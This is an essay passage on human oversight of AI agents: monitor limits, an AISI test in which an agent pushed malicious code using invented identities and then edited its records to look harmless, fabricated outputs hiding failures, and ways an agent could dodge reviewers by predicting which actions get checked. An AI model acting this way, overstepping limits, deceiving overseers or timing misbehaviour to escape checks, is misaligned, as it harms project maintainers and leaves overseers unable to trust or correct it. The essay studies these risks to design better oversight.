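Jain and colleagues give another reason to keep people involved that doesn't depend on people being the better judges today. Developers use human judgements to train models towards human values. As models take on work that people struggle to evaluate, careless or mistaken ratings could reward answers that only look good. The team wants to use AI to strengthen people's judgement so that people can still guide training when models are better than experts at the task. Their argument makes sense for questions about what people value, but is less convincing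 for a question such as whether a command deletes a database, because the answer is the same whoever checks.

Machine review also has limits. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic and others increasingly worry about monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning. As models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking internally, leaving less for such monitors to read. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

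Anthropic's interpretability team is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Some of them translate this activity into text, and the company already uses monitors based on them. But in its December 2026 update, the team considered the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

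None of this makes people better at working out what a model is thinking. A person reading the same answers and written reasoning as an AI monitor lacks the same information, and can read much less. The case for human factors is that people have to decide how far to trust each monitor and investigate when two of them disagree. Lindsey writes that there is a growing need to find the root causes of misbehaviour and explain them publicly. AI tools can help investigate, but the people in charge need to know which findings come from a tool that might be wrong.

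### When a person was the last barrier

In July 2026 AISI was testing AI models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some of the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software. A human maintainer recognised the contribution as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

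AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The incident shows that people still catch some important problems, but one refusal can't establish how often they do. The same maintainer might have accepted a better disguised contribution.

The maintainer also had several advantages over a typical user of a coding agent. The contribution came from a stranger, so the maintainer had no particular reason to trust it. It couldn't go into the project unless a maintainer accepted it, and the maintainer had little to lose by refusing it. By contrast, someone who has asked an agent to do some work wants it finished and has to interrupt the agent to say no. A company could recreate some of these advantages by having a colleague who doesn't need the work approve an agent's riskiest changes.

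People also contributed to the incident. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models became more capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable unless the agent went beyond the intended task. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but nobody at the institute noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring software flagged unusual traffic. Staff worked out what the traffic meant, then stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour.

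AISI responded mainly with technical changes, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also decided to require an active justification for internet access in future, which changes how people make the decision. A human factors engineer would probably approve of this order of priorities, which resembles the FDA's.

### When the system misleads its overseers

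The agent in the AISI test also changed the evidence by editing its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody publicly challenged its contribution. This is a serious difficulty for human factors engineering, because most of the field's evidence comes from machines that fail unintentionally. The sensor on the Lion Air flight gave a false reading, but the timing of the fault didn't depend on whether the pilots were distracted. AISI couldn't say in August whether the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, but a maintainer faces much the same problem either way.

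Airport screening is the closest human factors has come to this problem, because smugglers hide things on purpose. But a smuggler has few attempts and risks arrest each time, whereas an AI agent may make thousands of requests, and its developer may train later versions on how people responded.

Such training could produce misleading behaviour even if nobody intends it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat the approvals as a sign of good work. The next version of the agent then learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They use the loop to answer the view that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that careless approvals are a poor way to train a model to behave well. The full loop is a hypothesis, but research they cite supports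 parts of it. Agents that couldn't complete a task sometimes hid the failure by making up files or replacing a source they couldn't open with another.

If an agent can predict when people will miss something, their average rate of catching errors is not a safe guide. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of hidden defects overall but only 8% of one kind. The average is useful for ordinary mistakes, which are a mixture of kinds, but a deceptive agent could introduce only the kind of defect that people nearly always miss. It could also wait until late in a session, when Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands.

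Some human factors methods should still work against such a system, while others would need changes or could do harm.

| Method | Does it survive? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Function allocation | Yes | Judge each reviewer by the worst case, including whether the agent could influence it |
| Independent evidence | Yes, and it matters more | Take the evidence from records the agent can't edit |
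| Realistic tests with users | Yes | Have a red team design the planted requests and choose their timing |
| Practice on planted cases | Partly | Keep adding new kinds, since practice helps mainly with similar ones |
| Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure | Doubtful | Also send a random sample of cases where it is confident |
| Learning trust from a track record | Doubtful | Check actions that the agent can't predict, and limit what it can do |

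Function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines, is still useful because some protections work even against a persuasive agent. The agent might convince an engineer that a backup is unnecessary, but it can't delete a backup that its login can't access. People can then concentrate on decisions for which no such barrier exists, such as whether a contribution to a software project is useful and safe.

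Independent evidence becomes more important because an agent's account of its work may be part of the deception. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest giving it a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. An honest agent should report that the file is missing. The test can reveal an agent that makes things up, but an agent that recognises the test could pass it and still mislead people elsewhere.

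Realistic tests need an opponent that adapts to the reviewer, unlike the planted faults in a medical device test, which don't adapt to the nurse. A red team could study how reviewers work and look for the wording, timing and type of request that gets past them. It should also try social pressure. Most approval experiments show the participant a command on a screen, whereas the agent in the AISI test invented other people to argue for its code. A test could include messages from supposed colleagues who need the change urgently. The main measure should be how many reviewers resist the red team's most successful tactic, because an agent that found the same tactic could use it every time.

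Trust calibration is the method with the most serious problem, because it normally assumes that people can learn how reliable a system is from its past behaviour. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers check 2,000 chosen at random and recognise half of the harmful ones they see. They should find about ten, and would almost certainly find at least one. But if the agent knows in advance which 2,000 actions they will check, it can confine all 100 harmful ones to the other 8,000. The reviewers would then see 2,000 harmless actions, as they would with an honest agent, and could not tell from that record which kind they had.

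Choosing the checks after the agent has acted makes them harder to predict, but it doesn't help against an agent that behaves well for months while waiting for a valuable opportunity to misbehave. Lee and See wrote that people can base their trust in automation on how a system works and what it is for, as well as on how it performs. The first two matter more when a system may be deceptive, but nobody can yet inspect a frontier model well enough to be sure of them. A company that widens an agent's permissions after a year of good behaviour should therefore also consider how much damage the agent could do with them if it misbehaved.
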